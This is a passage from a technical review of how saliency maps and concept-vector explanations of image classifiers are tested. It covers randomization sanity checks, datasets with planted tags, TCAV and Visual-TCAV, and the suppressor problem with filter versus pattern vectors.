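- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps marked the shape for one network and the digit for the other.
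- They put two photographs side by side, one from a group of categories that included espresso and banana and one from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label always came from the espresso group. After training, the maps marked only the relevant photograph, while those of a random network marked both.

Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, but a map that highlights the espresso and not the baboon must reflect something the network learned, so guided backpropagation is not simply an edge detector.

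This does not make it trustworthy on ordinary portraits. Khakzar and colleagues found that its maps for different categories were nearly identical within a single trained network, so a poor choice of random network can't explain that result. Each CelebA photograph also shows one aligned face, which is the property Yona and Greenfeld warn about. If the map of such a face barely changes when the encoder is randomized, the method may be insensitive, or the trained and random encoders may respond to the same places.

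Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the map method. One of the networks, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation blocks nothing and gives the plain gradient. In another, Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps, and structural similarity stayed high because the trained and random maps shared this pattern. Brocki and Chung also saw a checkerboard in their blue-square map and attributed it to the encoder's filters moving in steps of more than one pixel. A structural similarity score for their encoder could therefore be misleadingly high too.

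### Noise and top-down randomization

Guided backpropagation does worse than plain gradients in the weight test, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that it did substantially better when they blurred the highlighted regions of photographs and measured how far a classifier's confidence fell. They gave two reasons why, of the two, the weight test might be misleading.

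One is that the test rewards noise. For two patches with the same average, structural similarity reduces to this, where C is a small constant:

```
similarity  =  (2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)
```

With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, identical patches score 1. Unrelated patches have zero covariance and score 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so part of their change under randomization may be unrelated to what the network learned.

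The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a lake's surface, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that, with random weights, the less active group will contribute more to a positive output at most about 3% of the time.

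Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the network's outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

They argue that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's explanations, but can't rank the methods that pass. They do not reject the idea that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They acknowledge that their own comparison also has a weakness, because covering parts of a photograph gives the network an unusual image.

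### Later versions of the tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents two revisions that address these problems. One, the smooth version, adds slight noise to an image 50 times, averages the maps, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. With the noise averaged out, gradient maps looked much more alike before and after randomization, while the scores for guided backpropagation maps barely changed. The largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another, so noise accounts for some of the original difference, but a large gap remains.

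The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins, measures how evenly they spread over the bins (the entropy), and computes the relative increase after full randomization:

```
score  =  (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before
```

A method that always returned noise would have about the same entropy both times and score near zero, so it would lose the advantage that Binder and colleagues criticised. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. This version assumes that a random network should produce a more complex map, and a method could meet that condition without marking the right pixels.

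Papers from 2026 still use the weight test, with changes that reflect this criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and edge directions but omits structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary check. SplitLRP, one of its methods, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after a classifier's last three layers were randomized. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomized every parameter at once and remade the maps of 100 photographs. The new maps had a correlation of 0.28 with the originals, and the overlap between the selected regions (shared area divided by combined area) was only 0.04.

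The remaining dispute is mostly about how to interpret a failed test. Guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, as the paired photographs showed, and can find regions that matter to the output. It is much less clear that it can distinguish one output from another in the same photograph, as a concept saliency map must.

### Tests for an unsupervised encoder

A VAE has no class labels to shuffle before training. But a concept saliency map depends on an encoder, a set of attribute labels and a concept vector, and a researcher can randomize each of them:

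| Randomize | Leave unchanged | Meaning if the map hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights, then recompute the vector | Photographs and attribute labels | Training the encoder contributed little to the map |
| Attribute labels, then recompute the vector | Encoder and photographs | The map does not depend on which people are smiling |
| Concept vector | Encoder | The map shows what affects the code in general |

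The examples and figures in the rest of this part are calculations, not published results.

**Randomizing the encoder.** The researcher has to recompute the concept vector because the old one refers to codes that no longer exist. Even then, an untrained encoder can produce a convincing map. Suppose the encoder is linear, so that z = Wx for a table of random weights W, and let d be the average photograph of smiling people minus the average photograph of the others. Then:

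```
concept vector  c    =  W d
map             Wᵀc  =  WᵀW d
```

If the weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the average of WᵀW over many random encoders is a multiple of the identity matrix. The average map is then proportional to d. Because the faces in CelebA are aligned, d and the average map are probably strongest around the mouth, even though the encoders have learned nothing. A single random encoder would give a noisier map, and ReLUs would distort it further.

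Showing d itself next to the concept saliency map is therefore useful. Planting a shape at a different position in every photograph would be an even better test. The average difference would then be a faint smear, and an encoder could not pass the test by reproducing it.

**Shuffling the attribute labels.** The shuffled version of Brocki and Chung's procedure is cheap, because the encoder stays as it is and only the averages need recomputing. Assume 2,000 images on each side and a code of 400 numbers, as in their VAE, each with a variance of 1. A difference between two random groups would be zero in an infinite sample, but here chance gives it some length:

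```
variance of each number in the vector  =  1/2000 + 1/2000  =  0.001
expected squared length                =  400 × 0.001      =  0.4
typical length                         =  √0.4             ≈  0.63
```

Correlations between the numbers in the code would not change the vector's expected squared length. The vector would be shorter if some numbers hardly varied, as can happen in a VAE.

If smiling shifts the average code by a distance of 3, the vector from the correct labels would be about 3.07 long, since the same sampling error adds 0.4 to its squared length. The shuffled vector is about a fifth as long. If the encoder is about equally sensitive in both directions, the shuffled vector's gradient map should also be about a fifth as strong.

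This difference disappears if software rescales each map so that its brightest pixel is white. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1, and rank correlation ignores overall strength anyway. The difference also disappears under rescaling with guided backpropagation and rectified gradient, because multiplying the concept vector by a positive number multiplies their maps by the same number, provided that rectified gradient sets its threshold at a percentile. The real and shuffled maps should therefore share a brightness scale, ideally with the lengths of the two vectors shown beside them.

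Histograms of concept scores should also come from images that were not used to compute the concept vector. The shuffled vector separates the two random groups by 0.4 on average on the 4,000 images used to compute it, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the groups puts about 62% of these images in their assigned group, whereas the figure would be 50% on new images.

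**Drawing a random vector.** A random direction in 400 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given concept vector, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.05 in size. Yet the two vectors' maps can look alike. Suppose an encoder gives the code (10 · x1, x2). The concept vector (1, 1) has the map (10, 1), and the random vector (0.6, −0.8) has the map (6, −0.8). Pixel 1 is brightest in both because it affects the code much more than pixel 2 does.

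The map (10, 1) is correct, since pixel 1 affects that concept score most. But we learn little about this concept in particular from the brightness of pixel 1. We could draw 100 random vectors of the same length as the real one, compute a map for each, and check whether each pixel's value in the real map is unusual among its values in the random maps. Repeating the label shuffle 100 times would often be a fairer comparison, because the vectors obtained from shuffled labels vary most in the directions in which the codes vary.

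### Interpretable features from random transformers

Sparse autoencoders have produced meaningful-looking results even from an untrained language model. They rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers often have another language model describe each feature and then test whether the description predicts where in a text the feature is active.

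In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with weights replaced by random numbers. In many settings, descriptions of the features predicted their activations about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

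As a control, they fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each token (a word or part of a word), so a repeated token got a different input each time. The scores fell to near chance. The scoring method could therefore detect a lack of structure, and the random networks evidently had some structure. A random network still responds consistently to each token, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever a certain token appears.

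When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature, they found that features in trained networks covered a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in random networks mostly remained tied to one or a few. Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method, since "active on this word" is the easiest kind of description to verify. One commenter recalled that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023 and could make little sense of the features that went beyond single tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained networks, and do not claim that they learn nothing.

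*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model as trained and restricted the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test that edits the model's behaviour. The directions were not purely random, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to the starting direction. But the differences are so small that the usual scores can't show whether training found the right directions.

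The same problem could arise with faces. A random encoder preserves much of the image, including its edges and the position of the mouth. So a recognisable map is weak evidence that the encoder has learned a concept, unless maps from random encoders look clearly worse.

### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

A method that gives the same map for every concept vector can't show which pixels matter to smiling in particular. A useful method therefore has to pass the randomization tests, provided that the correct map differs before and after randomization. It may not differ in the cases of Binder and colleagues' skip connections and Yona and Greenfeld's single digits. Two random draws can also give similar maps by chance, so the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends repeating the randomization several times. It also describes sensitivity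 to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Passing is not sufficient, because a method that passes will still pass if we shift all its maps 20 pixels to the left, wrapping them around at the border. The shift doesn't change the rank correlation between the trained and random maps, but the map for "smiling" now marks the cheek and the background instead of the mouth.

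A faulty concept vector can also pass these tests. A vector that mixes smiling with hair colour still changes drastically when the labels are shuffled, because it comes from the correct labels. A method with a blind spot can pass too. Rectified gradient hides a black square in every network, even if the rest of the map changes completely.

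## Photographs with written tags that control what a classifier uses

A stronger check than randomization requires a network whose cues the experimenter knows. The experimenter can create one by writing labels into the training photographs. If pictures of cucumbers carry the word "cucumber", a classifier can learn to recognise the vegetable, the word or both. The experimenter can make the word more or less useful by changing how often it is correct.

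The experimenter trains several copies of the classifier, each on photographs with tags of a different reliability, and tests each copy on photographs with the tags removed or swapped. If a copy is 95% accurate with tags and 94% without them, it didn't need the tags. If its accuracy falls to 33% with three classes, which is chance level, it must have relied on the tags. A good explanation method should lead to the same conclusion without access to these test results.

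### The TCAV experiment

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used this design to check TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a concept pushes a classifier towards a class:

```
S(x)        =  (gradient of the class score with respect to a layer's responses) · (concept vector)
TCAV score  =  share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero
```

A score of 1 for "striped" and "zebra" means that, for every zebra picture, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. To filter out meaningless vectors, the researchers fit each one repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

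The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written in the image. A noise parameter p set the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. The researchers trained four networks with different values of p and tested them on pictures without captions. They computed concept vectors for the objects from pictures of each class, and vectors for the captions from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

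For cabs, the networks relied more on the object than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the object. Accuracy on cucumber images without captions rose with the noise level, as did the TCAV score for the object.

Accuracy on photographs without captions shows whether the network can recognise the object alone, but not whether a caption would influence its prediction. A network could recognise every uncaptioned cab and still classify a cab captioned "cucumber" as a cucumber.

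### What people concluded from saliency maps

An ordinary saliency map should be able to show the same information, since the caption and the object are in different places. The researchers tested this with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used the networks trained with p = 0 and p = 1, and made maps with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

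Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. Each task showed four photographs with their maps. The worker rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and their confidence on a five-point scale.

The maps correctly conveyed the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between the cues or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. The two types of map never both led to the correct answer.

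The maps may still have been right. Suppose a caption covers 5% of a picture with an importance of 3 per pixel, and a cab covers 40% with an importance of 1 per pixel. The cab has the larger total, 40 against 15, but the caption is three times as bright. A worker who chose the caption would have given the wrong answer after reading the picture in a natural way.

The comparison with TCAV is also uneven, because the workers never saw any TCAV scores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both TCAV and saliency maps with people. They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had planted. Among participants who knew that such signals might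 be present, the median rating of a flawed classifier was 2 with TCAV, 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. Among those who didn't know, it was 3 with either method and 4 with no explanation. TCAV therefore helped people more than the maps did, but only when they knew that such signals might be present.

### How Visual-TCAV makes a map and a number

TCAV gives one score for a whole class and doesn't show where a concept is. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a map of where the concept is in each image and a number for how much it contributes to a class there. The method uses feature maps, which are grids of how strongly each filter in a convolutional layer responds at each position.

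They compute a concept vector as a difference of means and average it over positions, which leaves one weight p_i for each feature map F_i. The concept map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

```
M(position)  =  max(0, p_1 · F_1(position) + p_2 · F_2(position) + ...)
```

They then rescale M to run from 0 to 1, with limits taken from the concept's example images and from the negative examples. Call the result M′. For the attribution, they use integrated gradients to calculate how much each response of the layer contributes to the class score, drop the negative contributions and rescale the rest. If A_i holds these contributions, and p′_i is the weight with negatives set to zero and the largest scaled to 1, then:

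```
attribution  =  sum over positions of  M′ · (p′_1 · A_1 + p′_2 · A_2 + ...)
```

For example, take a layer with two feature maps and three positions:

```
F_1  =  (4, 2, 0)        F_2  =  (1, 1, 2)        p  =  (0.5, −0.5)
weighted sum   =  (1.5, 0.5, −1)
M              =  (1.5, 0.5, 0)
M′             =  (1, 1/3, 0)          with limits 0 and 1.5
A_1  =  (0.6, 0.3, 0)    A_2  =  (0, 0, 0.1)      p′ =  (1, 0)
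attribution    =  1 · 0.6 + 1/3 · 0.3  =  0.7
```

If another class depended only on F_2, the concept's attribution for that class would be 0, but the map would stay the same. The map shows where the layer responds to the concept, whether or not any class depends on it.

This concept saliency map differs in kind from Brocki and Chung's. Averaged over all positions, the weighted sum is 1/3 here, which equals the dot product of the weights with the average responses. The map therefore divides a concept score among positions in the layer, apart from the negative parts it removes. It does not trace the score back to pixels, and each position in a deep layer responds to a large patch of the photograph.

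Elisha and colleagues compute their ConEx maps with nearly the same weighted sum, but they build their vectors from cut-out regions of images. They object that Visual-TCAV uses whole images, so its concept vectors can also encode the background.

### Tags that contradict the object

De Santis and colleagues repeated the caption experiment with a harder test. Their classes were cucumber, taxi and zebra, and their tags were the letters C, T and Z in coloured squares of random size at random positions. They made five datasets, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images, and trained one network on each. For testing, they put a wrong tag on 200 images of each class, so that the two cues pointed to different answers:

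| Object | Tag in training | Tag in the test | Answer if the network reads the tag | Answer if it looks only for C and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | C | T | Taxi | Taxi |
| Taxi | T | Z | Zebra | Zebra |
| Zebra | Z | C | Cucumber | Cucumber |

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers. Even when few training images had tags, the networks classified most cucumbers as taxis because of the T. The attribution of the cucumber fell with accuracy, while that of the T rose. The attributions for zebras and the C tag also followed the accuracy. Every network recognised taxis easily except the one trained with tags on all images, which was also the only one where the attribution of the taxi dropped to almost zero.

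The network trained with 100% tags learned to recognise zebras by the absence of the C and T tags. It called any image with neither tag a zebra, whether or not a Z was present, so the nearly zero attribution of the Z was correct.

The Z has to be left out to show that it makes no difference. The wrongly tagged images alone could not have shown this, because a network that uses all three tags and one that does not use the Z give the same answers on every one of them, as the last two columns of the table show. Under the rule that a drop in accuracy means reliance on the tag, the Z should have had a high attribution, and a method that gave it one would have looked right.

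The absence of a tag is as hard to show on a saliency map as the absence of a watermark. Suppose the network's scores are 3 · C for cucumber, 3 · T for taxi and always 1 for zebra, where C and T are each 1 if that tag is present and 0 otherwise. When neither tag is present, the network predicts zebra. The zebra score is constant, so its gradient is zero at every pixel and a map based on that gradient marks nothing in the photograph. De Santis and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and integrated gradients didn't pick out the Z either.

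### Why the attributions did better than TCAV scores

In the network trained without tags, TCAV scores were high for the objects and showed no positive influence of the tags, as they should. In the other networks, the scores were high for both objects and tags, even where accuracy had collapsed. This happened because TCAV counts only the sign of S(x), while an attribution also takes its size into account. For example, if a class score is 5 · z1 + 0.1 · z2, the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) have sensitivities of 5 and 0.1 in every image, but both get a TCAV score of 1.

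In a second comparison, De Santis and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can read images, to judge from an explanation whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right in 98% of cases with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. However, the Visual-TCAV explanations also named the two concepts, showed example images and gave a numerical attribution for each concept. GPT-5 could have answered by comparing those two numbers, so the result is weak evidence of the maps' quality.

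They also tested larger networks without tags. They removed the part of the layer's responses that lay along a concept vector and measured how far the class score fell. Removing the concepts with the highest attributions generally lowered the score most. This supports the ranking of the concepts but not their names, because the attribution and the removal use the same vector, and their results could still agree if the "striped" vector stood for grass.

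### Comparing the maps with the position of the tag

These experiments establish how much a concept drives a class. The known answer is a fact such as "this network relies on the T", which doesn't specify a position. The attribution can therefore pass the test even if the map is poor. In the example with three positions, a useless map that is 1 everywhere would change the attribution only from 0.7 to 0.9, and the concept might well keep its rank.

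In the main experiment, the concept maps appear only as examples. But the program that drew the tags also recorded their positions, and in an appendix De Santis and colleagues used these positions to choose among ways of rescaling the maps. For the network trained with 100% tags, they measured the overlap between map and tag as shared area divided by combined area, adapted to allow for intermediate brightness. The average over three layers was 0.43 for the C, 0.45 for the T and 0 for the Z. On images without the tag, the maps for C and T were almost completely dark.

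An overlap of 0.43 is better than it may seem, because the layers have coarse grids, the coarsest only 7 by 7. If a tag covers a block of 2 by 2 cells and the map fills a block of 3 by 3 around it, the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44. On a 7 by 7 grid, a map with the value 1 everywhere would score 4/49, or 0.08. The scores are therefore consistent with maps that are in the right place but spill over the edges, although an average could also come from a mixture of very good and very bad maps.

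The map for the Z may be faithful even though it scored zero for localisation. The network hardly learned the Z, so a dark map could be correct. One could test this by checking whether the concept score separates images with a Z from images without one, as Brocki and Chung did for their black squares.

The appendix compares ways of rescaling one kind of map, not Visual-TCAV with other methods. A full test of the maps would use the same tag positions but also score an edge detector, which might find a letter in a coloured square too. It would make maps for "taxi" and "T" from the same photograph to check that only the map for "T" favours the tag, and it would cover the tag to see how far the concept score falls. *GCAV* (2025), which combines concept vectors from several layers, still compares its maps with Visual-TCAV maps by eye, and rates its own higher because they are more concentrated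 on, for example, a zebra's body.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues show why a test also needs networks that ignore the tag. They put the hospital tag "MGH" on hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. To measure reliance, they added the tag to images that a network had placed in other age groups and counted how often it switched to "pre-puberty". They treated a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. Then they compared ordinary saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using structural similarity:

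| Task and method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation has the best scores in the middle column, but its maps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. Without normal networks in the test, it would have ranked first. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better in the network that did not use the tag.

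A concept map needs a slightly different control, a network whose concept score doesn't change when the tag appears. A layer can represent a tag that the classifier never uses, and a map for the concept "tag" should then still be bright. Training without tags doesn't guarantee a dark map either. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks received the most importance in networks that had never seen one in training.

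### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built BAM, a benchmark that scores maps by position. They cut out objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random places into scenes of 10 kinds, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This gave 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

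They then checked which cue each network used. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly from 94% to 95.5%. Painting the scenes grey cut the scene network's accuracy to 10% and did not reduce the object network's. A map should therefore give the object's region more importance in the object network than in the scene network, and Yang and Kim use the difference in average importance as a score. Comparing two networks also catches a method that gives everything zero importance, which would otherwise seem to avoid false alarms.

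Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods, and TCAV, which gives a single number for the object, did slightly better. In a finer version, the researchers pasted a dog into every image in some of the scene classes, from 1 class up to 10. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all the scene classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. TCAV and Grad-CAM closely followed this decline in the dog's effect, but guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's outline.

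Another score uses only the scene network and measures how often a pasted object gets less importance than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions score about 50%. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on this score, but plain gradients had done poorly on the difference between networks, so a single score would have given a misleading ranking.

For concept maps, the natural version would compare the maps for "dog" and "bamboo forest" in one photograph and one network. Comparing the object network with the scene network would give a less clear result, since the scene network may represent dogs without using them to classify the scene.

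BAM and the tag experiments mostly involve networks that can classify an image from one region. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) used images of a letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. They trained networks on rules that combine several objects, such as "both boxes are present" or "read the letter unless the large box is there". They then checked each network on every combination of objects its rule covered, including those with objects missing. This kind of check reveals when a network ignores Z.

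When the rule depended on one object, most methods placed an average of more than half of the importance on that object, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. When the rule depended on several objects, all the methods got worse, and integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered the scores further.

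## Comparing the concept vector with a known direction

A saliency map can describe a concept score exactly and still mislead people if the concept vector behind the score doesn't represent the concept. Checking the vector requires knowing the direction in which the concept shifts the network's codes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this direction with pairs of images that differ only in the concept, then tested how closely two common kinds of concept vector match it.

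A filter vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier, as in TCAV. The classifier is usually a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between codes with the concept and codes without it. A pattern vector reverses the prediction:

```
filter vector h:     label  ≈  h · code + constant
pattern vector h:    code   ≈  label × h + constant
```

Fitting a pattern vector takes one simple regression for each number in the code. With yes-or-no labels, the result is the difference of means that Brocki and Chung use.

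### Pairs of images that differ in one concept

Pahde and colleagues controlled the concept in three datasets:

- On ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks had to sort into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- With FunnyBirds, a program that draws synthetic birds, they made ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a red wing of a certain shape.

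The true direction for an image is the difference between its code with the concept and its code without it. For the birds, the version without the concept has a random part in place of the defining one. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the true direction, averaged over all images. Separation is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher concept score than a random image without it.

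The pattern vectors had better alignment in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and on all three datasets. The filter vectors had better separation.

The alignment test somewhat favours the difference of means, because the average of all the true directions is the average code with the concept minus the average code without it, which is also a difference of means. This definition of the true direction is still reasonable, because it measures how adding the concept changes the code.

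Another of their experiments doesn't depend on that definition. They retrained the networks to stop relying on the timestamp by penalizing use of the concept vector's direction. On skin images that all had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before this correction, 36% after it with the SVM vector and 69% with the pattern vector. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. The gain was much smaller for EfficientNet-B0, from 55% to 61%. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with timestamps but fell from 84% to 76% without them.

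A single true direction may not exist. If adding the concept shifts one image's code along (1, 0) and another's along (0, 1), the best single vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured a related effect by finding the direction that most promotes a concept's tokens in a given context. When transferred to other contexts, these directions kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment. That result concerns how a direction affects the output, while a concept score depends on how the input shifts the code. It is still a reason to report the spread of the cosine similarities as well as their average.

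### Why better separation can mean worse alignment

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how a filter vector goes wrong. In a two-pixel version, the concept raises pixel 1 by 1, and unrelated room lighting raises both pixels equally. The encoder passes the pixels on unchanged, so the concept vector and the map are the same.

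| Concept | Lighting | x1 | x2 | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Present | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best classifier has the weights (1, −1). It subtracts the lighting and separates the images perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the true direction, (1, 0), is only 0.71. Its map marks pixel 2 as strongly as pixel 1.

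The average image is (2, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, so the difference of means is exactly (1, 0). But the score it gives an image still depends on the lighting. A dark image with the concept scores 1 and a bright image without it scores 2, so one of the four possible comparisons is wrong and the separation is 0.75.

The filter vector depends on the noise as much as on the concept. If the lighting affected pixel 2 only half as strongly, the best weights would be (1, −2), although the concept would still be in the same place.

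Differences in scale can also make filter vectors align poorly with the true direction. Suppose the true direction and the classifier's weights are both (1, 1), and the first number in the code becomes 1,000 times larger. The true direction becomes (1000, 1), but the classifier now needs a much smaller weight on the first number to make the same predictions. Its weights become (0.001, 1), and the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.002. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. In their experiments, rescaling the numbers before training improved the filter vectors' alignment, but the pattern vectors still aligned better.

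The noise is visible in maps too. For the birds, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the gradient of the class score at the last convolutional layer by the concept vector, element by element. In VGG16, the pattern vectors gave maps that marked the defining part, while the filter vectors gave noisy maps. For a wing, the negative noise outweighed the positive values on the wing, so the total was negative, which wrongly suggested that the wing lowered the class score. In ResNet-18, every kind of vector got a perfect TCAV score, but the maps were positive over the whole image and didn't locate the part.

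### What it means for a pixel to drive a score

Pixel 2 in the lighting example carries no information about the concept. Its average is 1 whether the concept is present or not. Yet the classifier needs it, because it helps to remove the lighting from pixel 1. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Whether it drives the score (1, −1) depends on what we change:

- If we edit pixel 2 alone and set it to zero in the first image, the score rises from 1 to 3.
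- If we change the lighting in the room, both pixels change together and the score stays the same.
- If we only observe images, knowing pixel 2 doesn't help us predict the score.

The map (1, −1) is faithful to this score, because editing either pixel changes the score. But someone who reads the map as a picture of where the concept appears will be wrong about pixel 2. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the usual tests of faithfulness can't establish that an explanation is correct. Removing a suppressor makes a classifier worse, so a method scores better on these tests if it marks the suppressor. The paper proposes that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzed a two-feature problem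 and found that several popular methods violate this condition, while the pattern method gives the suppressor exactly zero importance.

The condition is useful for finding where a concept appears, but it reveals little about a particular network. A pixel can be associated with smiling in the photographs but have no effect on the smile score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as statistical dependence. Haufe and colleagues are more cautious, calling their condition necessary but not sufficient.

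They also argue that the right explanation depends on its purpose. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. It may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another variable. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs should see sex marked in both cases. A regulator needs to know which of the two is happening, and an importance map doesn't show that. Likewise, the right map is (1, −1) for someone who wants to know which pixels can change the classifier's score, and (1, 0) for someone who wants to know where the concept appears.

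Using the difference of means doesn't guarantee the map (1, 0), because the encoder itself can cancel the noise. Suppose it turns the two pixels into the code (x1 − x2, x2). For the four images in the table, the average code is (1, 1) with the concept and (0, 1) without it, so the concept vector is (1, 0), which is the true direction in code space. But the concept score is x1 − x2, so the gradient map is (1, −1) and marks the lighting pixel again.

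Kindermans and colleagues found signs that real networks do this. They learned a direction from the data for each unit in VGG16, and these directions captured more of the information in the units' inputs than the units' weights did. They also point out that guided backpropagation doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the same result as the plain gradient in a linear model. Their method, PatternNet, replaces the weights with the learned directions during the backward pass. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) instead approximate the network around one input with a linear model and convert that model's weights into a pattern. On synthetic images, this reduced the importance wrongly given to suppressors.

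### Lipstick and makeup

The lighting disappears from the difference of means because it is equally common with and without the concept. An attribute that tends to accompany the concept stays in the vector, as hair colour did with smiling, and its weight depends on how often the two occur together. Suppose the first number in a code is 1 for lipstick and the second is 1 for heavy makeup, and makeup occurs in 80% of the images with lipstick and 10% of the others. Then:

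```
average code with lipstick      =  (1, 0.8)
average code without lipstick   =  (0, 0.1)
concept vector                  =  (1, 0.7)
```

The map for "lipstick" now also marks the makeup, 70% as strongly as the lipstick. If we choose the images so that half of each group has makeup, the averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the concept vector is (1, 0) again.

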